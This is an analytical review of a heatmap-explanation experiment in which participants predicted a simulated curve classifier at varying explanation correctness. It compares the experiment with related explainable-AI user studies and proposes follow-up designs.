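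Participants began with 20 training curves. For each one, they looked at the curve and its heatmap, predicted whether the AI would answer "Class A" or "Class B", and then saw the AI's answer. They could learn the rule (a peak meant A, a valley meant B) only from this feedback. They were then tested on 20 new curves, with heatmaps but without feedback. Accuracy is the share of these 20 test predictions that matched the AI's answer, so guessing gives about 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations.

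### Two tests for each comparison

Baer and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they collected any data. Of the five comparisons they planned, three were between a lower level of correctness and 100%, and two were between neighbouring levels (85% and 70%, and 70% and 55%).

For each comparison, the team tested whether accuracy was lower in the group with the less correct heatmaps. This test could miss a real drop if the study was too small, so they also ran a non-inferiority test to see whether the data ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 curves) or more.

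Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, with a standard error of about 4.2 points. The drop is 1.6 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.66 required by the test for a difference. It is also only 0.8 standard errors from 10 points, and the non-inferiority test requires 1.66 as well. The data are compatible both with no drop and with a drop of more than 10 points, so the result is inconclusive.

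### Where accuracy fell

| Correctness | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

The five comparisons came out as follows:

| Comparison | Drop in points (95% confidence interval) | Drop found? | 10-point drop ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 (−1.7 to 14.8) | No | No |
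| 100% to 70% | 14.6 (7.0 to 22.2) | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 (9.0 to 24.0) | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 (1.9 to 14.2) | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 (−3.2 to 7.0) | No | Yes |

Less correct heatmaps made people worse at predicting the AI, at least once correctness had fallen to 70%. The team did not correct for running several comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive, but the three drops they found would survive even a strict correction. For five comparisons, it would require p-values below .01, and the largest p-value among the three drops is .006.

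Baer and colleagues call each of these three drops a "meaningful reduction". They define a drop as meaningful if the test detects it and the data are consistent with a drop of 10 points or more. The estimated drop from 85% to 70% is only 8.1 points, so a drop can be called meaningful without being known to reach 10 points.

Accuracy at full correctness averaged 69%, but few participants scored near that average. Scores were bimodal, with one cluster near 50% and another far above it. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. The chance of doing that by guessing is about 0.6%, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. If they averaged 90%, the other 28 averaged about 52%.

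In the groups with 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. The spread of scores was also close to what guessing would produce. The standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, compared with 11.2 if everyone had guessed on 20 curves. The 70% group's average was slightly above 50%, by a little more than two standard errors, so a few people in it had probably learned something.

The group at 100% correctness learned early in training. Its cumulative accuracy, the share of all predictions so far that were right, was reliably above 50% from the seventh curve on. The other groups never reached that point, but this is a little misleading for the 85% group, which did clearly better than guessing in the test. Cumulative accuracy includes the first few curves, when everyone has to guess, so learning late in training hardly raises it.

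### Is there a threshold?

Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which most people can no longer predict the AI. They acknowledge that four levels are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, and that the first two steps down were similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. Only the second of these steps, from 85% to 70%, was statistically significant.

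The averages also fit a steady decline, since a fall of 5.5 points at every step lies inside all five confidence intervals in the table. The step from 85% to 70% was 1.5 points larger than the step from 100% to 85%, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −11 to 14 points. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about which step is larger.

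Accuracy had little room to fall between 70% and 55%, so the flat stretch there is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. The 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing. For accuracy to drop by another 10 points, the 55% group would have had to score about 44%, which is worse than guessing. That could happen if the displaced heatmaps consistently made peaks look like valleys, as they did for the simple reader in the earlier calculation. But participants received feedback during training, and people who notice that they are usually wrong will change their answers. Heatmaps at 55% may therefore be much worse than heatmaps at 70%, even though the scores are similar.

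Baer and colleagues also cite the distribution of scores. With less correct heatmaps, fewer people reached high accuracy and the rest stayed near 50%, so accuracy did not fall evenly across the group. This is good evidence that individuals either find the rule or don't. But it doesn't show a threshold in correctness, because the share of people who find the rule could fall steadily as the heatmaps get worse.

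The participants' descriptions of the rule support a threshold better than their accuracy does. Two coders judged whether each description named the peaks or valleys that decide the class. They counted 14 descriptions that did at 100% correctness, 17 at 85%, 4 at 70% and 2 at 55%. The share did not appear to decline from 100% to 85% correctness, but it fell from 33% to 8% between 85% and 70%. The 95% confidence interval for that fall is roughly 10 to 40 percentage points. If there is a threshold, these counts suggest it lies below 85%. However, the team treats the descriptions as exploratory, and short answers are hard to code; the coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

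A larger study could settle whether heatmaps that are 85% correct are worse than perfect ones. The team had planned for scores to have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the group that saw 100% correct heatmaps, because that group split into people who learned the rule and people who didn't. If the true drop is 6.6 points and scores vary as much as they did here, a study would need about 125 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. A drop of that size would not be trivial, because if people who find the rule average 90% and the others 50%, 8 fewer people in a group of 51 would find it.

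### Predicting the AI and describing its rule

At full correctness, participants who described the rule correctly could usually apply it, and 12 of these 14 people got at least 80% of the test curves right. But 11 of the 23 people who scored at least 80% did not describe the rule correctly. Nine of them described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern.

The 11 people without a correct description may have learned to recognise the two kinds of coloured stretch without being able to say how they differed. Some may also have used a different rule that works, such as looking only at the left half of the coloured stretch and answering "A" if the curve rises there. If the peak is a triangle that fills its window, this rule gives the right answer for about 96% of series with correct heatmaps. Someone who described it as "an upward trend" could easily have been coded as "incorrect".

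Whether these 11 people understood the AI depends on what understanding means. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating it as a set of abilities, which they sort into six groups:

- Recognizing: knowing what a piece of information, such as a heatmap, stands for.
- Assessing: judging whether an output is adequate.
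- Predicting: anticipating what the system will do.
- Intervening: changing the input or the system to get a desired result.
- Explaining: saying what caused an output or how the system works.
- Designing: specifying a system that meets given requirements.

Forward simulation measures how well people can predict the classifier's output, and their written descriptions measure part of how well they can explain it. Speith and colleagues note that a person can learn to predict a system just by observing its inputs and outputs, whereas explaining it requires putting knowledge into words. On this view, it is unsurprising that 11 people could predict the classifier's output but not explain it.

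Other authors disagree about whether being able to predict an AI's output is enough to count as understanding it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, follows Speith and colleagues in counting a person as understanding something if they have at least one of the relevant abilities. By that standard, all 23 high scorers understood the AI. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues instead that being able to replicate a process doesn't necessarily mean understanding it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, describes a "functional" understanding that depends only on how outputs relate to inputs, and suggests this may be enough for most users.

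Speith and colleagues' answer seems the most useful because it depends on the person's purpose. In their example, a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. A consultant who wants to know where a client should apply only has to predict the ranking. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether a protected attribute influenced it, and a developer who wants to correct the system needs to be able to intervene. Baer and colleagues' results apply directly to people in the consultant's position, but less to the applicant or the developer.

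A researcher could use the same synthetic data to test whether people know how to intervene to change the AI's answer. Participants would see a Class A curve and choose which of two altered versions changes the answer: one with a valley in place of the peak, or one with the same peak on a new random walk. The generator determines which choice is correct, and participants wouldn't have to write or say an explanation.

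Baer and colleagues also discuss what the score measures in terms of mental models, which are people's ideas of how something works. They credit Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, with distinguishing people's models of the subject, the AI and the explanation, any of which can affect performance. The curves are abstract, so there is no subject for participants to know about, but the score still combines the effects of the other two models. Someone can fail because they misunderstand the AI or because they don't know how to use a heatmap.

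The heatmaps were also on the screen during the test, so it is unclear whether participants with 55% correct heatmaps never learned the rule or learned it but couldn't find the peak in the test curves. Participants' descriptions of the rule give slight evidence of the second problem. At 100% correctness, only 2 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly got less than 80% of the test curves right, compared with 9 of 17 at 85% correctness. Baer and colleagues suggest that such cases partly reflect coding errors, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description. A future experiment could separate learning the rule from applying it by training some people with correct heatmaps and testing them with displaced ones.

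### Prediction and real decisions

Even a perfect measure of how well people predict an AI's output might not show whether an explanation helps them make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this, also with a simulated AI. The AI's task was to determine from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and the researchers made it wrong on 6 of 24 meals. It gave either four similar meals for which it supposedly had the fat content, or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, as an explanation.

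In an online experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In another experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation. When people saw both a recommendation and an explanation, the two kinds of explanation again led to similar accuracy overall. But this experiment revealed a difference that the prediction task had not. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals were right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw lists of ingredients.

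Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in a prediction task but can ignore it and follow the AI when making a decision. The accuracy results from the two tasks conflicted only for cases in which the AI was wrong. But catching errors is one of the main reasons to explain an AI, and Baer and colleagues' simulated classifier makes no errors.

Baer and colleagues accept that people who can predict an AI may not make better decisions with it. They argue that helping people predict is still a minimal requirement, since explanations that can't do this in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is plausible for their curves but probably isn't true of every use. Speith and colleagues point out that a person can notice that an output is inadequate without being able to predict what the system will do. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlighting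 the edge of an X-ray, far from the patient's lungs, has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even if they couldn't have predicted it.

### What participants thought they understood

Researchers cannot evaluate explanations just by asking people whether they understood. Baer and colleagues had participants rate five statements about the explanations, adapted from a widely used questionnaire. At 100% correctness, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI.

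In the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, ratings of the five statements correlated with accuracy at between .28 and .43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. The team suggests that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most. Even in the first group, the ratings were somewhat related to accuracy among the 23 people who scored at least 80%, but hardly at all among the other 28.

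Low correlations between people's ratings of their understanding and their scores are weak evidence that they judge it poorly when most of them are guessing, because their scores then differ mostly by luck, which ratings can't predict. Many of those 28 people were probably guessing, and so were nearly all of the people in the two lowest groups. By a rough calculation, chance accounts for about 70% of the variance in scores at 70% correctness and about 80% at 55%, compared with 15% at full correctness. The correlations in those two groups would probably be low even if people judged their understanding well.

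The 85% group is more informative because chance accounts for only about a third of the variance there. Its participants did differ in how well they could predict the AI, but most of the ratings didn't reflect these differences. But with about 50 people, a correlation has to exceed roughly .28 to differ reliably from zero, so the contrast between the 100% and 85% groups needs replication.

Buçinca and colleagues found a different problem with ratings, which is that people's preferences depended on the task and did not always favor the more useful explanation. Among participants who predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred explanations that showed similar meals. Among those who made their own decisions, 63% preferred lists of ingredients, even though these left them worse at catching the AI's errors.

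Baer and colleagues propose asking future participants to think aloud, which could show how they use the heatmaps. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with 11 people who made their own decisions about the meals. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, which matched the results of the prediction task rather than the earlier decision task. The team suspects that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. Thinking aloud could therefore also change how well future participants learn from the heatmaps.

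### Learning a category or learning an AI

One could object that the participants learned to tell two categories apart, not how an AI classifies curves. They saw curves, guessed whether each was an A or a B, and found out whether they were right. Psychologists have long used this procedure to study how people learn categories. The study could have used the same curves, heatmaps and correct answers if its instructions had described two kinds of signal and never mentioned an AI.

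Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, did almost exactly this with photographs. They wanted to teach people to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and handwritten Chinese characters. Learners named the category of 20 images with feedback and then of 20 more without it, the same numbers that Baer and colleagues used. Some learners' feedback was only the correct category, while others also saw a heatmap from a neural network that marked the important part of the image. When the program chose the training images at random, average accuracy in the test was:

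| Material | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Eye scans | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% |

These heatmaps came from a trained network, but Mac Aodha and colleagues claim only that people learned about butterflies and eyes, not that they came to understand the network.

The objection is correct that the two tasks are the same. Baer and colleagues' participants could still have learned about the AI by learning its decision rule, since a simulated classifier has no other properties. But the experiment provides no evidence about anything specific to AI, such as whether people expect a computer to use more complicated patterns than a person would. Researchers could test whether mentioning an AI affects performance by giving another group the same curves and heatmaps without mentioning one.

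If the task is category learning, earlier psychology experiments can also help explain the results. Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019), in *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, taught people to sort rocks into 12 categories and gave some of them short descriptions of each category's key features. The descriptions didn't help when they appeared in a caption under the picture. When they were tied to the relevant parts of the picture, participants became better at sorting rocks they had not seen before, including two days later.

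In that study, telling people what to look for helped only when they also knew where to look. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps show only where to look, which may partly explain why more than half of the people with perfect heatmaps did not reach 80% accuracy. However, Miyatsu and colleagues didn't test highlighting without words, so the comparison is only suggestive. A short note such as "the AI looks at the shape of the curve here" might have helped the 23 participants who described only the coloured areas, six of whom had fully correct heatmaps.

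Highlighting, even when accurate, doesn't always help people learn, either. *When More Is Not Better* (Kang, Ha and Lee, 2023) reports three more experiments with 12 rock categories, in which some participants took a test partway through learning. The test helped, but highlighting features brought no further benefit and sometimes made learning worse.

### What a group without heatmaps would have added

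Miyatsu and colleagues included a group that received neither captions nor highlighting, so they could say that captions failed and highlighting helped. Baer and colleagues gave everyone a heatmap, so their results show how much worse people do with displaced heatmaps than with correct ones, but not whether either kind is better than no heatmap.

Correct heatmaps probably helped, since the random walk hides the peak, but the size of the benefit is unknown. If people without heatmaps had averaged 50%, correct heatmaps would have added 19 points. If they had averaged 60%, because some learned to spot the peaks by eye, the benefit would have been only 9 points. Even real benefits can be hard to establish. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), people learned to tell bird categories apart and averaged 71.1% without explanations, 74.3% with ordinary heatmaps and 78.8% with a new kind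 of explanation that compares two images. The difference between the new explanations and none was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

A group without heatmaps would also have helped explain the low scores at 70% and 55% correctness. If that group had also scored about 50%, the displaced heatmaps probably neither helped nor harmed people. If it had clearly scored higher than the groups with displaced heatmaps, the heatmaps must have drawn people away from peaks they could otherwise have found. If people without heatmaps averaged about 60% and the spread of scores was similar, 50 more participants would have given the study an 80% chance of detecting such harm at 55% correctness.

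## How far the results apply to real models and explanation methods

Baer and colleagues' participants studied curves that measure nothing and predicted an AI that does not exist. Someone who concludes from the results that a 70% correct heatmap would also mislead a cardiologist relies on four premises:

1. Real heatmaps are wrong in the same way as the simulated ones.
2. Real models follow rules about as simple as "a peak means A".
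3. The people who use the heatmaps know nothing about the subject.
4. What these people need to do is predict the AI's output.

None of these is true of every real system, so it matters how much the results would change where each is false.

### How real heatmaps go wrong

Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by sliding one solid block sideways. They acknowledge that real methods may instead produce noisy or systematically biased attributions, which could affect people differently. In Zhou and colleagues' altered reviews, for instance, the attention weights were barely higher for the words that mattered. In the 2025 study of synthetic series, the attributions seemed to concentrate on the start and end of a level shift.

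The simple reader from the earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much the kind of error matters. This reader compares the curve's height in the middle of the highlighted window with its average height at the two ends. With a triangular peak, the reader's accuracy would be:

| Error in the heatmap | At 70% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Window displaced | 60% | 20% |
| Window too narrow, both ends of the peak missing | 98% | 96% |
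| Window too narrow, one end of the peak missing | 88% | 63% |
| Window too wide | 98% | 96% |

The percentage at the top is, for the narrow windows, the share of the peak that the window covers and, for the wide one, the share of the window that lies on the peak. A heatmap that covers only the middle 55% of a peak still gives this reader nearly all the information they need, but a displaced window with the same overlap makes the reader mistake most peaks for valleys.

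Scattered errors probably also do less harm than displacement. A heatmap that coloured 21 of the 30 points on the peak and 9 scattered points elsewhere would cover 70% of the peak and about 5% of the rest, so most people could see where the colour was densest. A consistent bias may also do little harm. If the block had always moved to the right, participants at the 55% level could have learned to answer "A" whenever the curve fell across it.

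The drop in accuracy at 70% may therefore overstate the harm from heatmaps that trim a feature or include some of its surroundings. It better reflects the harm from methods that highlight the wrong place.

Real methods also vary in correctness from one heatmap to the next, whereas each participant in the experiment saw only one level of correctness. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on silhouettes of their artificial birds. The heatmaps' similarity to the measured importance averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 with that average is about 0.49, so many of the heatmaps must have been nearly perfect and many others almost entirely wrong. As calculated earlier, a mixture of perfect and useless heatmaps can help a reader much more than heatmaps that are all displaced by the same amount, even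 when the average overlap is the same.

### Why a published score has no place on the scale

Baer and colleagues say it is unclear where an existing explanation method would fall between 55% and 100% correctness, because correctness values depend on the metric.

RISE, the best method on the time series made from bird outlines, shows the problem. Its similarity score was 0.52 and its ranking score 0.71. A rough calculation gives the scores that the experiment's own heatmaps would get on the same two metrics:

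| Heatmap | Similarity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% correct | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 85% correct | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 70% correct | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 55% correct | 0.34 | 0.70 |

RISE cannot be meaningfully placed on the experiment's percentage scale, because a bird's outline has several parts of unequal importance, whereas the experiment's curves have one block that is either important or not. Judged by similarity, RISE would fall between 85% and 100%, where some participants learned the rule, but judged by ranking it would fall at 55%, where hardly anyone did.

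Even the order of methods can depend on the metric. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity of the six methods but the highest ranking score. Perturbation scores are harder still to convert because nobody knows what score a perfect explanation of a given model would get.

A developer who raises a method's score from 0.42 to 0.52 can't use the experiment to predict whether anyone will understand the model better. To find out, the developer would have to show people the heatmaps from both versions of the method, preferably for a model whose rule is known.

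### Harder rules

Baer and colleagues chose a rule for the simulated classifier that depends on one short stretch of the curve, so that people could learn it in a single session. Even so, fewer than half of the participants who saw perfect heatmaps learned to predict the classifier's output well.

With a harder rule, correctness might appear not to matter. In SeqComb, the synthetic dataset described earlier, the class depends on whether two separate stretches rise or fall. A perfect heatmap would mark both stretches, but participants would still have to work out four classes from 20 examples. If nearly everyone failed with perfect heatmaps, accuracy could hardly drop further with worse ones. The experiment's 15-point gap between 100% and 70% correctness may therefore not hold for rules that are harder or easier than the one it tested.

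### A second design with constructed functions

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also used a known rule in place of a trained model, but varied the rule, the task and the kind of explanation. Its method, XAIsim2real, first tests explanations on simple programs that stand in for users, then tests the most promising ones on people.

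Each explanation is a list of weights, one for each input. The team constructed explanations to have chosen properties:

- Faithfulness: the weights reproduce the function's output at and around the given input.
- Sparsity: few of the weights differ from zero.
- Robustness: the weights change little between similar inputs.

The study compared four types of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. The last three were as faithful as their other requirements allowed.

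Three mathematical functions took the place of the AI:

- In the switching function, one input determines which of two others counts. The output is 1 if that input is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- In the wavy function, each input x adds 5 sin(20x) + wx to the output, which is a rapid wave on top of a straight trend with slope w.
- The patchwork function has ten inputs and applies one of four different sets of weights, depending on the value of the first input.

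The three tasks were forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and the forbidden-feature task. In counterfactual simulation, the user says whether the output would go up or down if one input changed. In the forbidden-feature task, the user decides whether the function relied on an input it was not allowed to use, as an employee might check whether a lending system uses gender.

The team simulated users with a decision tree that could make at most two yes-or-no splits in a row and learned each task from 10 examples. One version could multiply every input by its weight and add up the results, while the other used only the two largest weights, to imitate someone with limited attention. The team compared the four types of explanation in all 18 combinations of three tasks, three functions and two simulated users. The type of explanation made a difference in ten of them.

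Nofshin and colleagues chose four of these ten conditions to test with people. They recruited 287 participants, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants saw one type of explanation, learned from 10 examples and then answered 30 questions. The questions were about the health of aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. The explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher", with no mention of an AI.

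| Task | Function | Best for the stand-in | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Patchwork | Faithful | Faithful beat all three other types |
| Counterfactual simulation | Wavy | Robust | Robust beat sparse but not faithful |
| Forward simulation | Switching | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust but not robust |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Switching | Sparse | No significant differences |

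The stand-ins predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven appeared when all participants were included and 13 when only the better-scoring half of each group was, and none went in the opposite direction.

These results are less conclusive than they look from the counts. The median group had only 10 people. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the true difference between two groups of that size must be about 23 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the team's correction for multiple comparisons raises that threshold. Most of the ten missing differences could therefore be real but too small to detect. The 13 confirmations are also weaker evidence than the seven, because keeping only the better half of each group narrows the spread of scores and makes ordinary significance tests too lenient. The study also can't show how often such differences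 occur, because the team picked conditions in which the stand-ins had shown clear differences.

The results of the forward simulation task agree with those of Baer and colleagues. People predicted better with the faithful explanations, which gave the wrong output for about 7% of inputs, than with the sparse-and-robust ones, which did so for about 40%. In at least one condition, the scores also fell into two clusters, one near 30 out of 30 and the other near 15, the score expected from guessing. So with tables of numbers as well as with heatmaps, a large loss of correctness has harmed performance, and people have split into those who find a working strategy and those who don't.

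### What correctness is worth in other tasks

Small errors matter in the forbidden-feature task because the patchwork function sometimes gives the forbidden input only a small weight. A sparse explanation that keeps the two largest weights would show that weight as zero, and someone checking for compliance would then clear a system that had broken the rule.

The counterfactual task favoured robust explanations because the changes were large. In one question, an alien's temperature fell by 15. The trend for temperature had a slope of 20, so it lowered the output by 300, while the wave could change the output by at most 10. A robust explanation gives the slope of the trend, which leads to the right answer. A faithful explanation gives the function's slope near the alien's current temperature, which can be anything from −80 to 120 because of the wave. This slope is negative for about 44% of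 starting temperatures, and would then suggest that the output rises as the temperature falls.

This doesn't mean that people answering "what if" questions are better off with false explanations, because Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness close to the given input, and for a change of 15 the trend is the more accurate description. An explanation can be correct for small changes but misleading for large ones, so a correctness score is useful only if it covers changes of the size people ask about.

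The robust explanations may also have helped because, as the team suggests, explanations that never change are easier to ignore. Some successful participants ignored them and worked out the rule from the examples.

Most people who receive an AI's advice have to decide whether to follow it, which differs from all three tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations led people to follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time compared with 69.9% without them. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them recognise errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of such studies, concludes that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and notes that explanations can raise trust regardless of their quality.

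Explanations sometimes improve decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal study, people who judged meals with an AI's help were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% without. But people can improve this way by following good advice more often, without understanding the AI. The effect of an explanation's correctness on people's predictions therefore can't be used to estimate its effect on their decisions.

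### Simple tasks and expert users

Baer and colleagues defend their simple task by arguing that explanations that fail there are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Even if this is right, it gives no reason to expect that explanations that succeed with the curves will also succeed in a hospital.

The argument is sound if the harder setting only adds difficulties, since an explanation that failed in the simple setting would still fail with a more complicated rule or a noisier heatmap. But in a hospital, cardiologists could also draw on their own knowledge, which the experiment deliberately excluded.

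Suppose a heatmap should highlight the "M" shape in an ECG but lies slightly to its right. A participant who doesn't know what to look for would study the wrong stretch. A cardiologist would see the "M" beside the coloured area and guess that the heatmap was meant to cover it. Such knowledge could help a lot, since in the earlier calculation a reader who knew how far the window had moved got about 91% right instead of 60% at the 70% level. An explanation can therefore fail in a test with synthetic curves and still be useful to an expert.

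Studies with people also suggest that prior knowledge changes how an explanation works. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people explanations of a network that reads handwritten digits. When the digits came from the unfamiliar Kannada script, people's response times changed markedly, and so did their judgements of how correct and helpful the system was. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* suggests that ornithologists can judge an AI's advice better because they know about a bird's habitat, its migration and the differences between males and females, even if the AI mentions none of these.

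However, the cardiologist in this example has filled the gap with knowledge about hearts, not about the network. If the network relied on the hum of an old machine, the cardiologist could mistake a slightly misplaced heatmap for an imprecise marking of the "M" and come away with a false idea of how the network works.

Chen and colleagues found that people give more credit to explanations that fit their expectations. They asked 136 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education, a supposed model's prediction and the feature it was said to rely on. Among participants who thought that education mattered more than age and that both raised income, 91% agreed with predictions that were attributed to education, compared with 84% when the same predictions were attributed to age. Both explanations were invented, so the difference came from what participants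 already believed.

The defence of simple tasks therefore holds better for understanding an AI than for making good decisions with it. An expert can make a good diagnosis despite a poor explanation, but can infer the network's rule from that explanation only if the network uses the features the expert expects.

### Experiments that would extend the method

Baer and colleagues propose testing more overlap levels between 70% and 100%. Their 30-point window allows eight levels in between, because each one-point shift reduces the overlap by 3.3 percentage points. For the simple reader and a triangular peak, accuracy would be 93% at 87% overlap, 83% at 80% and 69% at 73%. Accuracy would thus fall increasingly fast as overlap decreased, without a sudden threshold. If real participants instead did equally well down to some level and then dropped to 50%, something other than the information in the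 window would explain their difficulty.

A follow-up experiment could keep overlap at 70% and vary the kind of error. If people shown heatmaps with windows that are too narrow or too wide did nearly as well as people shown perfect heatmaps, while people shown displaced windows did no better than chance, then a single overlap score would be a poor measure of an explanation's usefulness. The follow-up should also include a group without heatmaps, which the original experiment lacked.

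A more ambitious proposal is to vary separately whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct. When the AI is correct, an explanation that matches the AI also matches the task, so combining a correct or flawed AI with an explanation that matches either the AI or the task gives only three different situations. A researcher can get four by putting two patterns in every curve and having the heatmap highlight either one.

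Suppose a peak or valley determines the true class, as before, and every curve also contains an irrelevant fast or slow ripple. The correct AI uses the peak or valley, while the flawed AI answers "A" for a fast ripple and "B" for a slow one. The ripple and the peak or valley indicate different classes in half of the curves. Participants learn beforehand that peaks mean A, valleys mean B and ripples are irrelevant, because Chen and colleagues showed that explanations of a model can't reveal its errors to people who know nothing about the task.

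Take a Class A curve with a peak at points 41 to 70 and a slow ripple at points 131 to 160. The four versions of this trial are:

| AI | Its answer | Heatmap highlights | Correct about the AI? | Correct about the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A | Peak | Yes | Yes |
| Right | A | Ripple | No | No |
| Flawed | B | Ripple | Yes | No |
| Flawed | B | Peak | No | Yes |

Participants would first predict the AI's answer, then see it and decide on the true class themselves.

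- Right AI, peak highlighted: the participant sees the peak, predicts "A" and has good reason to accept the AI's answer.
- Right AI, ripple highlighted: feedback during training never fits a rule about ripples, so the participant can only guess the AI's answer. They may also reject the correct answer "A", because the AI seems to rely on something irrelevant.
- Flawed AI, ripple highlighted: the participant has learned from feedback that this AI answers "B" for slow ripples, and predicts "B". They know that its reason is bad, but the heatmap doesn't help them find the peak, so they may not know whether "B" is wrong.
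- Flawed AI, peak highlighted: the participant sees the peak and predicts "A", which is wrong. But once they see the answer "B", they can use the highlighted peak to overrule it.

With the flawed AI, a correct explanation of the AI should therefore help participants understand and predict it better than a false explanation would, but lead them to worse decisions in the task the AI is supposed to help with.
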